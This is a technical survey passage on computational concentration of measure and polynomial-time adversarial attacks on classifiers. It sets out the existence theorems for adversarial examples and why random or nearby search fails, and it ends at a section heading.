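# Computational concentration of measure and polynomial-time adversarial attacks

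## Classifiers, error regions and computationally bounded attackers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the well-known example of a stop sign that a recognition system reads as a speed-limit sign after a small perturbation. Geometry may partly explain why adversarial examples exist. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small, a property called concentration of measure. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, then almost every input has an adversarial example nearby.

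Computational concentration of measure is the study of whether an efficient algorithm can find a nearby point in the error region when one is known to exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an algorithm that does so when the coordinates of the input are independent. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved it to need at most a constant factor more changes than an attacker with unlimited computing power. For inputs of this kind, the results rule out relying on the attacker's limited computing power as a defence, an approach that cryptography had made look promising.

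### Risk and the error region

A classification problem consists of a probability distribution D over inputs and a ground truth function c, which assigns each input its correct label. For photographs, c is usually human judgement. The trained classifier, or hypothesis, is another labelling function h. Its error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and its risk is the probability that a random input from D falls in that region, Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

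Most of the theory depends on describing a classifier's errors by the set of inputs it gets wrong, not just by its error rate. A theorem about every set of probability 1/4 then applies to every classifier with a 25% error rate, whether it is a neural network or a lookup table.

The following example is a small case of a problem that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) worked out in general in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Inputs are strings of three bits, all eight equally likely. The correct label is 1 when the first and second bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The classifier wrongly uses the third bit in place of the second, so it outputs 1 when the first and third bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The two rules disagree only on 110 and 101, so the error region contains two of the eight inputs and the risk is 1/4.

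Four strings (111, 100, 010 and 001) are one bit flip away from the error region, and the other two (000 and 011) are two flips away. An attacker can therefore raise the error from 1/4 to 3/4 with one flip, and to 1 with two. Diochnos and colleagues measure both this adversarial risk, the probability that a random input lies within a given radius r of the error region, and the robustness, which is the average distance to it. In this example the average is exactly one flip. If the classifier were perfect, the error region would be empty and no number of flips would help the attacker.

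### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Papers on the subject disagree about what counts as success for the attacker. Write x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. Every definition looks at the new prediction h(x′), and Diochnos and colleagues sorted the literature by what each author compares it with:

- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the altered input.
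- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's output has moved, rightly or wrongly.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to recover the correct label of the original input.

The toy classifier shows that they differ. We start from 111, whose true label and predicted label are both 1, and flip one bit.

| Altered string | True label | Prediction | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
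|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no |

On 011 the classifier is right, because the flip changed the true label and the prediction changed with it, yet this counts as a successful attack under both prediction change and corrupted instance. On 101 the classifier is wrong, but there is no successful attack under either definition. The two definitions agree in all three rows because the classifier is correct on the original instance, 111. They differ if the original instance is 110, which the classifier gets wrong. Flipping the last bit then corrects the mistake, which counts as an attack only under prediction change.

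These gaps can be large. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity functions, which label a string by whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the set flips the true label. A perfect parity classifier therefore has corrupted-instance risk 1 against an attacker who can flip one bit, but error-region risk 0 against any attacker.

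The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose the true label is 1 only when 5 particular bits are all 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only when those 5 and 95 others are all 1. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker needs about 50 flips on average to change the prediction but at most 6 to reach an input the classifier gets wrong. The classifier seems robust by the first measure only because it almost always outputs 0. Learning algorithms can produce overlong rules like this. FIND-S, a textbook example, starts by requiring every bit to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a training example with true label 1 violates it. If the truth depends on 30 bits out of 100, only about one random string in a billion has label 1, so a training set of ordinary size will almost certainly contain none, and FIND-S will keep all 100 requirements.

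For many practical problems the distinction doesn't matter. If small changes never alter the true label, as with imperceptible changes to a photograph, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If the classifier is also correct on the original inputs, the prediction-change definition is equivalent to both.

Learning theorists mostly prefer the corrupted-instance version because checking it requires only the label of x, whereas checking the error region requires the true label of x′, which may never have been labelled. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) use this version to prove that, in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) bound both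 prediction change and corrupted-instance risk for classifiers trained on Gaussian data.

Corrupted-instance risk is convenient, but it has a drawback when the radius is large. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), once the attacker can reach the whole space, a constant function minimizes corrupted-instance risk, while the true labeling function still minimizes error-region risk. The attacks on classifiers in the following sections target the error region unless the text says otherwise. A guarantee under one of the other definitions does not protect against these attacks unless the true label is stable under small changes to the input.

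### Measuring a perturbation

Four distances between vectors come up repeatedly. The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates in which two vectors differ. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the difference, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate. Between (0, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4, 0), the Hamming distance is 2, the ℓ1 distance is 7, the ℓ2 distance is 5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 4. On bit strings, the ℓ1 distance equals the Hamming distance, while the ℓ∞ distance between any two different strings is 1, so it can't distinguish small changes from large ones.

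The choice of distance determines which attacks count as small. Consider an image of a thousand pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Turning ten pixels from black to white is a change of 10 in Hamming distance and 1 in ℓ∞. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 1,000 in Hamming distance and 0.01 in ℓ∞, and a viewer would probably not notice it. Both changes are 10 in ℓ1. Work on images often uses ℓ∞ because it treats such faint changes as small. The strongest results on efficient attacks concern Hamming distance, which counts how many coordinates the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes.

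Those results also assume a product distribution, meaning a distribution over vectors whose n coordinates are independent, each with its own distribution. Three cases come up constantly:

- uniform bits, where every coordinate is a fair coin flip;
- the uniform cube, where every coordinate is a random number between 0 and 1;
- the isotropic Gaussian, where every coordinate follows the same bell curve around zero, so that the cloud of points looks alike from every direction.

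Pixels in a photograph are not independent, since a pixel in a patch of sky is very likely to match its neighbour. Etesami and colleagues therefore say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voices. However, the definition allows a coordinate to be any block of data, not just a number, so a coordinate could be an entire labelled photograph.

### Changing the input and changing the training data

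That freedom lets one theorem cover two different kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input that the trained classifier is about to label. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the learning algorithm produces a bad classifier. Both terms appear in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official vocabulary that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

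Attacks on the training set have the same form as evasion attacks if we treat the training set as a single point. If the training set consists of m independent examples, it comes from a product distribution with m coordinates, one per example, and the Hamming distance between the original and altered training sets is the number of examples the attacker replaced. The attacker's target set S contains the training sets that lead the learner to a hypothesis with a defect the attacker wants, such as a mistake on one particular person's file. In an evasion attack, S is the error region. In both attacks, the attacker receives a random point and tries to move it into S while changing few coordinates. The number it changes is its budget, which some theorems state as an average and others as an upper bound.

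The initial measure, written ε, is the probability that the random point lies in S before any attack. In the toy example ε is 1/4. Much of the literature on images uses ε for the size of the perturbation, but this report never does. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody remark that a prediction-change attack can be described in the same way, with S as the set of inputs that h labels differently from the original input.

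### What the attacker can compute

The adversarial risk is the probability that a suitable x′ exists within the radius, even if x′ is hard to find. A string of 1,000 bits has more than 10^57 neighbours within thirty flips. An unbounded attacker, as assumed in information-theoretic results, can examine all of them, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot, because its running time must stay below some fixed power of the input size. In the theorems here, that bound may also depend on 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the probability that the attack does not end in S.

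The target set S may be too large to list, so the attacker instead uses two black-box oracles. A membership oracle takes a point and returns whether it lies in S. A sampling oracle returns fresh random points from the distribution. When S is the error region, a membership query evaluates h and c at the point and compares their labels.

This attacker is weak in that it sees only answers to its queries, not the classifier's internal weights or gradients, which makes a successful attack more damaging. However, it also gets substantial help, because something must provide the true label of every artificial input it creates.

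### The hope taken from cryptography

Cryptography relies on the difference between these two attackers. An attacker with unlimited computing power can break any method that encrypts long messages with a short key by trying every key. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, which is too many to try in practice. Perhaps a classifier could likewise have adversarial examples around almost every input and still be safe to use, because no feasible computation finds them.

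In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) defined computational robustness through a game like those cryptographers use to define security. A challenger draws training data, trains a classifier h on it, and draws a fresh test example x with label y. The attacker receives x and y, may query h and draw samples from the distribution, and then submits some x′. In the simplest version, the attacker wins if x′ is within the permitted distance of x and h(x′) ≠ y (the corrupted-instance condition). The classifier is computationally robust if no polynomial-time attacker wins much more often than a stated base rate, even if an unbounded attacker could.

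Limiting an attacker to efficient computation may protect a classifier, but how much it helps depends on the problem. The number of ways to alter a long vector grows exponentially with its length, which rules out a blind search but not other kinds. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that on product distributions under Hamming distance, an attacker loses little by having to be efficient, once the initial error is not too low. Garg and colleagues constructed a learning task on which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the loss is enormous. They left open which of the two cases image classification resembles.

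A separate line of work studies how computational limits can stop the defender from training a robust classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that relies on statistical averages of the data can find it. The hope borrowed from cryptography is that computational limits will instead stop the attacker from finding adversarial examples.

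## Why concentration forces adversarial examples to exist

The r-neighbourhood of a set S of inputs consists of every point within distance r of S. If S is a classifier's error region, the probability of its r-neighbourhood is the adversarial risk at radius r. Showing that every classifier is vulnerable therefore requires a lower bound on how fast a set's probability grows as the set expands. The concentration function gives this bound as the smallest probability of the r-neighbourhood of S, over all sets S with probability at least ε.

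The three-bit classifier from the previous section is a small example. Its error region contains two of the eight strings, and six strings lie within one flip of that region. For any two three-bit strings, at least six strings lie within one flip of at least one of them, so the concentration function at ε = 1/4 and r = 1 is 3/4. No other classifier with a 25% error rate can have a lower adversarial risk at that radius.

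Concentration needs randomness that is spread over many coordinates, and high dimension alone does not guarantee this. Suppose an input consists of n copies of a single coin flip, so that it is all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. The set containing only the all-zeros string has probability 1/2. The only other possible input differs from that string in all n coordinates, so expanding the set to distance r adds no probability until r reaches n.

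### Normal Lévy families

Mathematicians usually fix ε at 1/2 and track what the neighbourhood leaves uncovered. They write α(r) for 1 minus the concentration function at ε = 1/2, so a space is concentrated when α(r) falls quickly as r grows. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which

α(r) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · r² · n),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that do not depend on n. The name comes from Paul Lévy, who first noticed the effect on the sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, list many other examples, including Gaussian vectors and the uniform cube under Euclidean distance, and every product distribution under Hamming distance. Independence is not essential, since random permutations under Hamming distance also form a Lévy family.

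The formula assumes distances scaled so that two typical points are about 1 apart. On that scale, a radius of order 1/√n is enough to cover almost everything. Ordinary Hamming distance is n times larger, so the same radius corresponds to changing on the order of √n coordinates. Bounds of 1/√n and √n in different papers are therefore often the same result.

### The proof for Hamming distance

For product distributions, the proof needs only McDiarmid's inequality. Let f be a function of n independent coordinates whose value changes by at most 1 when a single coordinate changes. Then f falls t or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for the probability that it rises t or more above its mean.

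Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, proves the inequality by revealing the coordinates one at a time and recalculating the expected final value of f after each one. Each reveal changes this expectation by an amount that averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most 1. A standard lemma then bounds the average of exp(s × change) by exp(s²/8) for any s > 0, so after n reveals the average of exp(s × total change) is at most exp(s²n/8). By Markov's inequality, the total change reaches t with probability at most exp(s²n/8 − st). Setting s = 4t/n gives exp(−2t²/n).

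Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to S, and let a be the mean of f(x). Changing one coordinate of x changes f(x) by at most 1, so the inequality applies.

1. **The mean distance is small.** The distance is 0 exactly when x is in S, which happens with probability ε. Zero lies a below the mean, so ε ≤ exp(−2a²/n). Rearranging gives a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2).
2. **Few points are much farther away than the mean.** Take t = √(n ln(1/δ)/2), which makes exp(−2t²/n) equal to δ. At most a fraction δ of points then lie t or more above the mean.

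Together, the two steps show that all but a fraction δ of points lie within

r = √(n ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n ln(1/δ)/2)

changes of S. The shape of S plays no part in the proof, and its probability enters only through a logarithm.

Zhao gives this two-step argument for uniform bits, and Mahloujifar and colleagues prove the bound on the mean for all product distributions. For the bound that covers all but a fraction δ, they instead use an inequality by Michel Talagrand, which gives √(n ln(1/(εδ))). The two bounds are equal when ε = δ, and otherwise the one from McDiarmid's inequality is smaller.

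### An example with 10,000 bits

Suppose the input is 10,000 fair coin flips and the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, so ε = 0.01. Then ln(1/ε) is about 4.605, and the mean distance to the error region is at most √(10,000 × 4.605/2), or about 152 changed flips. Covering 99% of inputs means setting δ to 0.01 as well, so the second term adds another 152. The total before rounding is 303.5, so for any classifier with this error rate, changing at most 304 flips is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs.

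To see how much of this is slack in the proof, suppose the classifier errs exactly on the strings with at least 5,117 ones. The number of ones has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so such strings make up about 1% of inputs. The attacker does best by turning zeros into ones until the count reaches 5,117. About 99% of inputs have at least 4,884 ones, so 233 flips are enough for them, and the average number needed is about 117.

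The strings with at least 5,117 ones form a Hamming ball, which is the set of all strings within a fixed distance of a centre, here the all-ones string. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that Hamming balls expand more slowly than any other sets of the same size, so no error region of that size is harder to reach. The true worst case is therefore 233 flips, and the simple proof overestimates it by about 30%. Diochnos and colleagues did the same calculation for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits and found about 2.34√n flips each time.

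Most error regions are easier to reach than a Hamming ball. A classifier that errs only when the first seven bits are all 1 has an error rate of 1/128, or about 0.8%, and flipping at most seven bits moves any input into its error region.

Better accuracy helps the defender only a little. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound for 99% of inputs from 304 flips to 415.

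A perturbation of 233 flips is small compared with the distance between two random inputs, which differ in about 5,000 places. Spheres and Gaussian vectors behave similarly. The sets that expand most slowly are spherical caps on the sphere and half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) for Gaussian vectors. The table shows how far a set of probability 1% must expand, in the worst case, to cover 99% of the space when n = 10,000.

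| Inputs | Distance | Slowest-growing set | Radius needed | Typical distance between two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bits | Hamming | Hamming ball | 233 | 5,000 |
| Isotropic Gaussian, variance 1 per coordinate | ℓ2 | half-space | 4.65 | 141 |
| Sphere of radius 1 | ℓ2 | spherical cap | about 0.047 | 1.41 |

### From geometry to classifiers

Applied to a classifier, the argument has four premises:

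1. Test inputs come from a product distribution, and the size of an attack is the number of coordinates it changes.
2. The classifier's error region has probability at least ε.
3. An attack succeeds if the altered input lies in the error region.
4. The attacker may change r coordinates, where r is the sum of the two square roots above.

Therefore, all but a fraction δ of inputs can be turned into an adversarial example with at most r changes, though those changes may also alter the true label. This result depends on the classifier only through its error rate, so its architecture, training method and any added defence make no difference unless they lower that rate.

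Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a version for any concentrated space, not only product distributions. Let E be the error region, with probability at least ε. Choose r₁ so that α(r₁) < ε, and suppose that the r₁-neighbourhood of E covers at most half the space. The points outside it then have probability at least 1/2, so their own r₁-neighbourhood has probability at least 1 − α(r₁), which is more than 1 − ε. This second neighbourhood must overlap E, so some point of E lies within r₁ of a point that is farther than r₁ from E, a contradiction. The r₁-neighbourhood of E therefore covers more than half the space, and expanding it by a further r₂ with α(r₂) ≤ δ covers all but at most a fraction δ.

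The number of changes the attacker needs is small only relative to n, and only when n is large. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and the attacker wants to cause errors on 99% of them. For 100-bit inputs the bound is 31 flips, which is a large change, since two random 100-bit strings differ in 50 places on average. For million-bit inputs it is 3,035 flips, or 0.3% of the input.

The argument gives no method for finding the altered input; the sections on algorithms cover such methods. Later sections also examine whether real images are concentrated and whether the number of changed coordinates is a realistic measure of an attack.

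### The existence results of 2018 and 2019

Researchers published five papers with arguments of this kind within about a year, under different assumptions.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies an artificial task in which a classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. It proves that if a classifier errs on a fraction ε of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 1% error in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n is about 0.10.

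They also trained neural networks on the task. One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A gradient-based search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They then compared three architectures trained on varying amounts of data. In every case where they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the theory allows, so these networks could become much more robust only by making fewer mistakes.

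*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator function turns a Gaussian vector with d coordinates into an image. Suppose the image changes by at most L per unit of change in the vector. If no class has more than half the probability, over 80% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. After scaling, a typical image has length about √d, so 2L is a small change when L is far below √d. An attack succeeds here if it changes the classifier's prediction, so the theorem also covers classifiers that make no errors.

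Fawzi and colleagues also calculated the bound for a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They estimate that any classifier can be made to change its answer on a quarter of the images by perturbations of at most 10% of the image's norm. For the networks they tested, less than 1% was enough. Under their model of the data, concentration therefore explains only part of those networks' weakness, and the bound does not rule out classifiers at least ten times as robust.

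Diochnos and colleagues treated uniform bits under Hamming distance. Because they used Harper's theorem, their constants are the sharp ones in the example above.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed each class to have its own distribution on the sphere or the cube. The coordinates need not be independent, but the density must have a finite maximum U. On the cube, suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the volume to a given class. Then, with probability at least 1 − U · exp(−2πr²)/(2πr), a random member of that class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance r of a point that the classifier puts in another class. With U = 2 and r = 1, this probability is over 99.9%. For comparison, opposite corners of a 10,000-dimensional cube are 100 apart.

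The theorem is weak when U is large. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which confines each class to a small part of the cube. U can then grow exponentially with n, and the theorem may guarantee nothing. The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Under ℓ∞, the same formula is useful only when r is close to 1, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance.

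Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) replaced these separate geometric arguments with the general theorem above. Unlike the earlier results, it covers all product distributions under Hamming distance, but its constants are worse. They also applied the theorem to training sets.

| Result | Inputs | Distance | Success means | Must the classifier make errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | two concentric spheres | ℓ2 | error region | yes |
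| Fawzi and colleagues | images generated from Gaussian vectors | any norm | prediction change | no |
| Diochnos and colleagues | uniform bits | Hamming | error region | yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | bounded densities on the sphere or cube | several, including ℓ2 and Hamming | corrupted instance | no |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated space | the distance of that space | error region | yes |

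All five are existence results, as Mahloujifar and Mahmoody pointed out when they looked for efficient attacks. The five results also rely on idealized mathematical distributions. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal derivations in the field have this limitation.

### Classifiers with no errors

The argument does not apply to a perfect classifier. As ε approaches 0, ln(1/ε) grows without limit, and the bound is vacuous at ε = 0.

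The concentric spheres show that the objection is correct. A rule that compares the length of the input with 1.15 is always right on this task, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that can also be robust here using only distances between data points. Two random points on a sphere of radius R are almost always about R√2 apart. Linking all pairs of points that are at most slightly more than √2 apart therefore connects nearly all the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving a test point slightly does not alter this pattern.

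To avoid adversarial examples, a classifier's error rate has to be zero or extraordinarily close to it. Gilmer and colleagues tested this with a simple network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In 500 dimensions the ellipsoid has 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors exactly when all of them lie between about 0.59 and 1. When they trained it on an unlimited supply of fresh points, every coefficient ended up in that range, and there were no adversarial examples. When they limited the training set to a million points, 325 of the coefficients fell outside the range. The estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, too low for random testing to detect, yet adversarial examples existed.

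In another run, the researchers started the network from a perfect solution by giving it correct coefficients, then continued training. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples still appeared after 1,000 steps.

For 10,000-bit inputs, even an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ raises the bound for 99% of inputs to only 632 flips, about 6% of the input, and no ordinary test set could confirm an error rate that low. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that, in general, the attacker needs to change only a vanishing fraction of the coordinates unless the error rate shrinks exponentially with n.

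Even a perfect classifier cannot have stable answers in a concentrated space. The theorem applies to any set, so S can be the set of inputs with a particular true label. If there are two labels and each has probability at least 1%, then at least 98% of 10,000-bit inputs lie within 304 flips of an input whose true label is different. A perfect classifier gives the two inputs different answers, and both answers are correct. Fawzi and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that if human judgements of photographs are stable under small changes, then a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional Gaussian input cannot accurately model natural images.

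## What an efficient attacker must do, and why searching nearby fails

In the 10,000-bit example, the classifier errs on the 1% of strings with at least 5,117 ones. An attacker who draws random strings will find one of these errors after about 100 tries, but it will differ from the original input in about 5,000 bits. The hard part is finding an error within 304 flips, where the existence theorem guarantees one for at least 99% of inputs.

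### The definition

Take a distribution D over vectors with n coordinates, and a distance between vectors. D is computationally concentrated with radius r if there is an algorithm A that meets the following conditions for every target set S of probability at least ε:

- A receives a point x drawn at random from D, together with the numbers ε and δ.
- A may call a membership oracle for S and a sampling oracle for D as often as its running time allows.
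- With probability at least 1 − δ, A returns a point y that lies in S and within distance r of x. This probability covers both the draw of x and any random choices A makes.
- A's running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The radius r may depend on n, ε and δ. The definition is interesting only when r is small, because fresh sampling already finds distant members of S. In their main theorem, Etesami and colleagues achieve a radius of a constant times √(n ln(1/(εδ))) for every product distribution under Hamming distance, which matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor.

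The algorithm A is fixed before S is chosen, and S can be any set, so A can't have knowledge of a particular classifier built into it. *A Complexity Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahloujifar, 2019) traces the notion to an earlier paper by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody. That paper bounded the average number of changes, so the attacker can change more coordinates in some inputs if it changes fewer in others. Both papers require every replacement value to be one that the coordinate could have taken.

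For a product distribution, the sampling oracle is equivalent to a separate sampler for each coordinate, so the attacker can redraw one coordinate and keep the rest fixed. Etesami and colleagues treat all distributions as discrete because a computer rounds even Gaussian inputs to finite precision.

The number of queries an attacker needs must depend on 1/ε. Suppose we build S by including each string independently with probability ε. Each new query then has probability ε of hitting S, whatever the earlier answers were, so the attacker needs about 1/ε queries to find one member. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, an attacker with only these two oracles would need about 10²⁰ queries to find an error in such a random set, even if almost every input has one nearby. The theorem's attack runs in time polynomial in n alone only when ε and δ are at least 1 over some fixed power of n.

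### Related search problems

The task resembles approximate nearest-neighbour search, where an algorithm is given a list of points and must quickly find one that is nearly as close to a given point x as the closest point on the list. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out two differences. First, S can be far too large to list. In the 10,000-bit example it has more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ members, and the attacker learns about them only through queries.

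Second, the attacker only needs the distance to be small on average, or below r for most inputs. It doesn't have to find nearly the closest member of S to each input, which makes the problem much easier. If S had one isolated member thirty flips from a 1,000-bit input, a nearest-neighbour algorithm would have to pick it out from more than 10⁵⁷ candidates. The attacker can ignore it and return a member of S that is farther away.

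Etesami and colleagues place their work among efforts to turn existence proofs into algorithms, such as the algorithmic versions of the Lovász local lemma. They distinguish it from an earlier algorithmic approach to concentration, Impagliazzo and Kabanets's *Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds* (2010). That paper studied the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that the sum of many independent 0–1 variables is far from its expected value. Instead of independence, it assumes the weaker condition that, for every group of k variables, the probability that all of them equal 1 is at most pᵏ. Under this condition, the probability that the fraction of the n variables equal to 1 reaches g is at most exp(−2(g − p)²n) for any g above p.

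Their proof picks a group of variables at random and considers the probability that all of them equal 1. The condition makes this probability small. But if large totals were common, it would be fairly high, because a random group is more likely to avoid every zero when the sample has few of them. The argument also gives an algorithm. When large totals occur noticeably more often than the bound allows, the algorithm samples random groups until it finds one that violates the condition.

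For example, suppose all n variables are copies of one fair coin flip. The total is then n half the time, which is more often than the bound for independent fair coins allows when n is large. The algorithm of Impagliazzo and Kabanets would return a group of two or more variables, since these all equal 1 half the time, while independent flips would do so at most a quarter of the time. It therefore works only when concentration fails, and it returns a set of dependent variables that helps explain the failure. A computational concentration algorithm instead works where concentration holds and returns a nearby point.

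### Flipping bits at random

The obvious attack, trying random points near x until one lies in the error region S, is too slow. Suppose x has exactly 5,000 ones, 117 short of S, and the attacker flips 304 bits at random. Each flip is about as likely to remove a one as to add one, so most flips cancel out. The number of ones typically changes by about 17, and the probability of gaining 117 is about 3 × 10⁻¹². The attacker would need hundreds of billions of tries, although changing 117 zeros to ones is enough.

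More flips improve the odds, but the result is then no longer close to x:

| Random flips | Typical change in the number of ones | Chance of reaching the error region |
|---|---|---|
| 304 | 17 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 30 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,700 | 38 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 50 | about 1 in 100 |

The search in the last row is no better than drawing a fresh string. Etesami and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that the problem gets worse as n grows. The attacker has to shift the count by order √n, but d random flips typically shift it by only about √d, so d has to be nearly as large as n. If we quadruple the length to 40,000 bits and double both the gap and the number of flips, the chance of success falls below 10⁻²⁰.

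### Candidates chosen in advance

An attacker who knows what this error region looks like can reach it easily, because turning zeros into ones always helps. Etesami and colleagues therefore hide which direction of change helps, so that clever guesses fail as well as random ones.

Let a be a random 10,000-bit string that the attacker doesn't know, and let S be the set of strings that agree with a in at least 5,117 positions. S is a half-space, and the original error region is the case where a is all ones. Suppose x agrees with a in 5,000 positions, and the attacker tries a candidate that differs from x in 304 positions. Because the attacker knows nothing about a, each change is equally likely to gain or lose an agreement, whichever positions the attacker chose. The candidate therefore lies in S with the same probability as before, about 3 × 10⁻¹². Even a list of a billion candidates has less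 than a 1% chance of containing a member of S.

The general theorem concerns non-adaptive algorithms, which write down their whole list of candidates before seeing any answers. It covers uniform bits with ε = 1/2 and any constant δ below 1/2. No such algorithm can use a list of polynomial length, with every candidate within n^0.9 changes of x, and succeed with probability 1 − δ for every S. (Any fixed power below 1 can replace 0.9.) A slightly simplified version of the proof goes as follows:

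1. Choose a at random, and let S be the strings that agree with a in at least half of their positions. S has probability at least 1/2.
2. For any given x, the number of agreements falls short of n/2 by at least c√n with a probability close to 1/2, if the constant c is small. We can choose c so that this probability is greater than δ.
3. Consider one candidate that differs from x in d positions. Its net gain in agreements is a sum of d random signs, so the gain reaches c√n with probability at most exp(−c²n/(2d)).
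4. When d is at most n^0.9, this is at most exp(−c²n^0.1/2), which eventually shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n. The total over a polynomial number of candidates is therefore still negligible.
5. So, averaged over the choice of a, the algorithm fails with probability greater than δ. There must be at least one particular a, and hence one particular S, for which it does.

With ε = 1/2, half of all inputs are already in S, so an attacker who does nothing succeeds half the time. For large n, searching a polynomial-size list of nearby candidates improves on this by at most a vanishing amount. The theorem holds even when the attacker can make far more changes than the roughly √n that concentration requires, so a moderately larger budget would not make the method work. Etesami and colleagues note that the result extends to any positive constants with ε + δ < 1. It cannot hold when ε + δ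 ≥ 1, because an attacker who does nothing then succeeds often enough.

### Why the attacker must query distant points

Etesami and colleagues show that choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help the attacker if every query stays within the permitted distance of x. This covers an attacker that starts at x, flips a few bits, and uses the result to decide what to flip next.

If the oracle answers yes to such a query, the attacker has found a point in S that is close enough to return, and the search ends. Until then, every answer is no, so the attacker can work out its entire sequence of queries in advance by assuming each answer will be no. This sequence is a non-adaptive list, so the previous theorem applies to it.

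An attacker with a budget of, say, n^0.6 changes must therefore query points more than n^0.6 changes away from x, even though it can't return any of them. Etesami and colleagues find this surprising because S can have any shape, so the region far from x need not resemble the region around it.

In the hidden-string example, the attacker can find the string a by querying far from x. Near x, almost every answer is no, so the answers carry almost no information. Among random strings, about 1% of the answers are yes, and which strings get a yes depends on a. Strings whose first bit matches the first bit of a lie in S about 1.02% of the time, compared with about 0.96% for the others. With four million random strings, this gap is more than five times the typical sampling error, so the attacker can tell the first bit of a. The same answers reveal the other 9,999 bits, with only a small chance of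 any mistake. The attacker then changes 117 of the positions where x disagrees with a, and the resulting string is in S.

Nearly all of those queries were about 5,000 flips away from x, and the attacker could have made them before receiving x. This doesn't contradict the theorem on non-adaptive algorithms, which applies to lists that must contain the point the attacker returns. A defender would struggle to block these queries, since random draws from D look exactly like ordinary inputs.

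Recovering a works only because S is a half-space. The algorithms in the next two sections handle arbitrary sets, but they also depend on distant queries, which they use to estimate how the value of one coordinate affects the chance that a random completion of the string lands in S.

### Attackers who see more than yes or no

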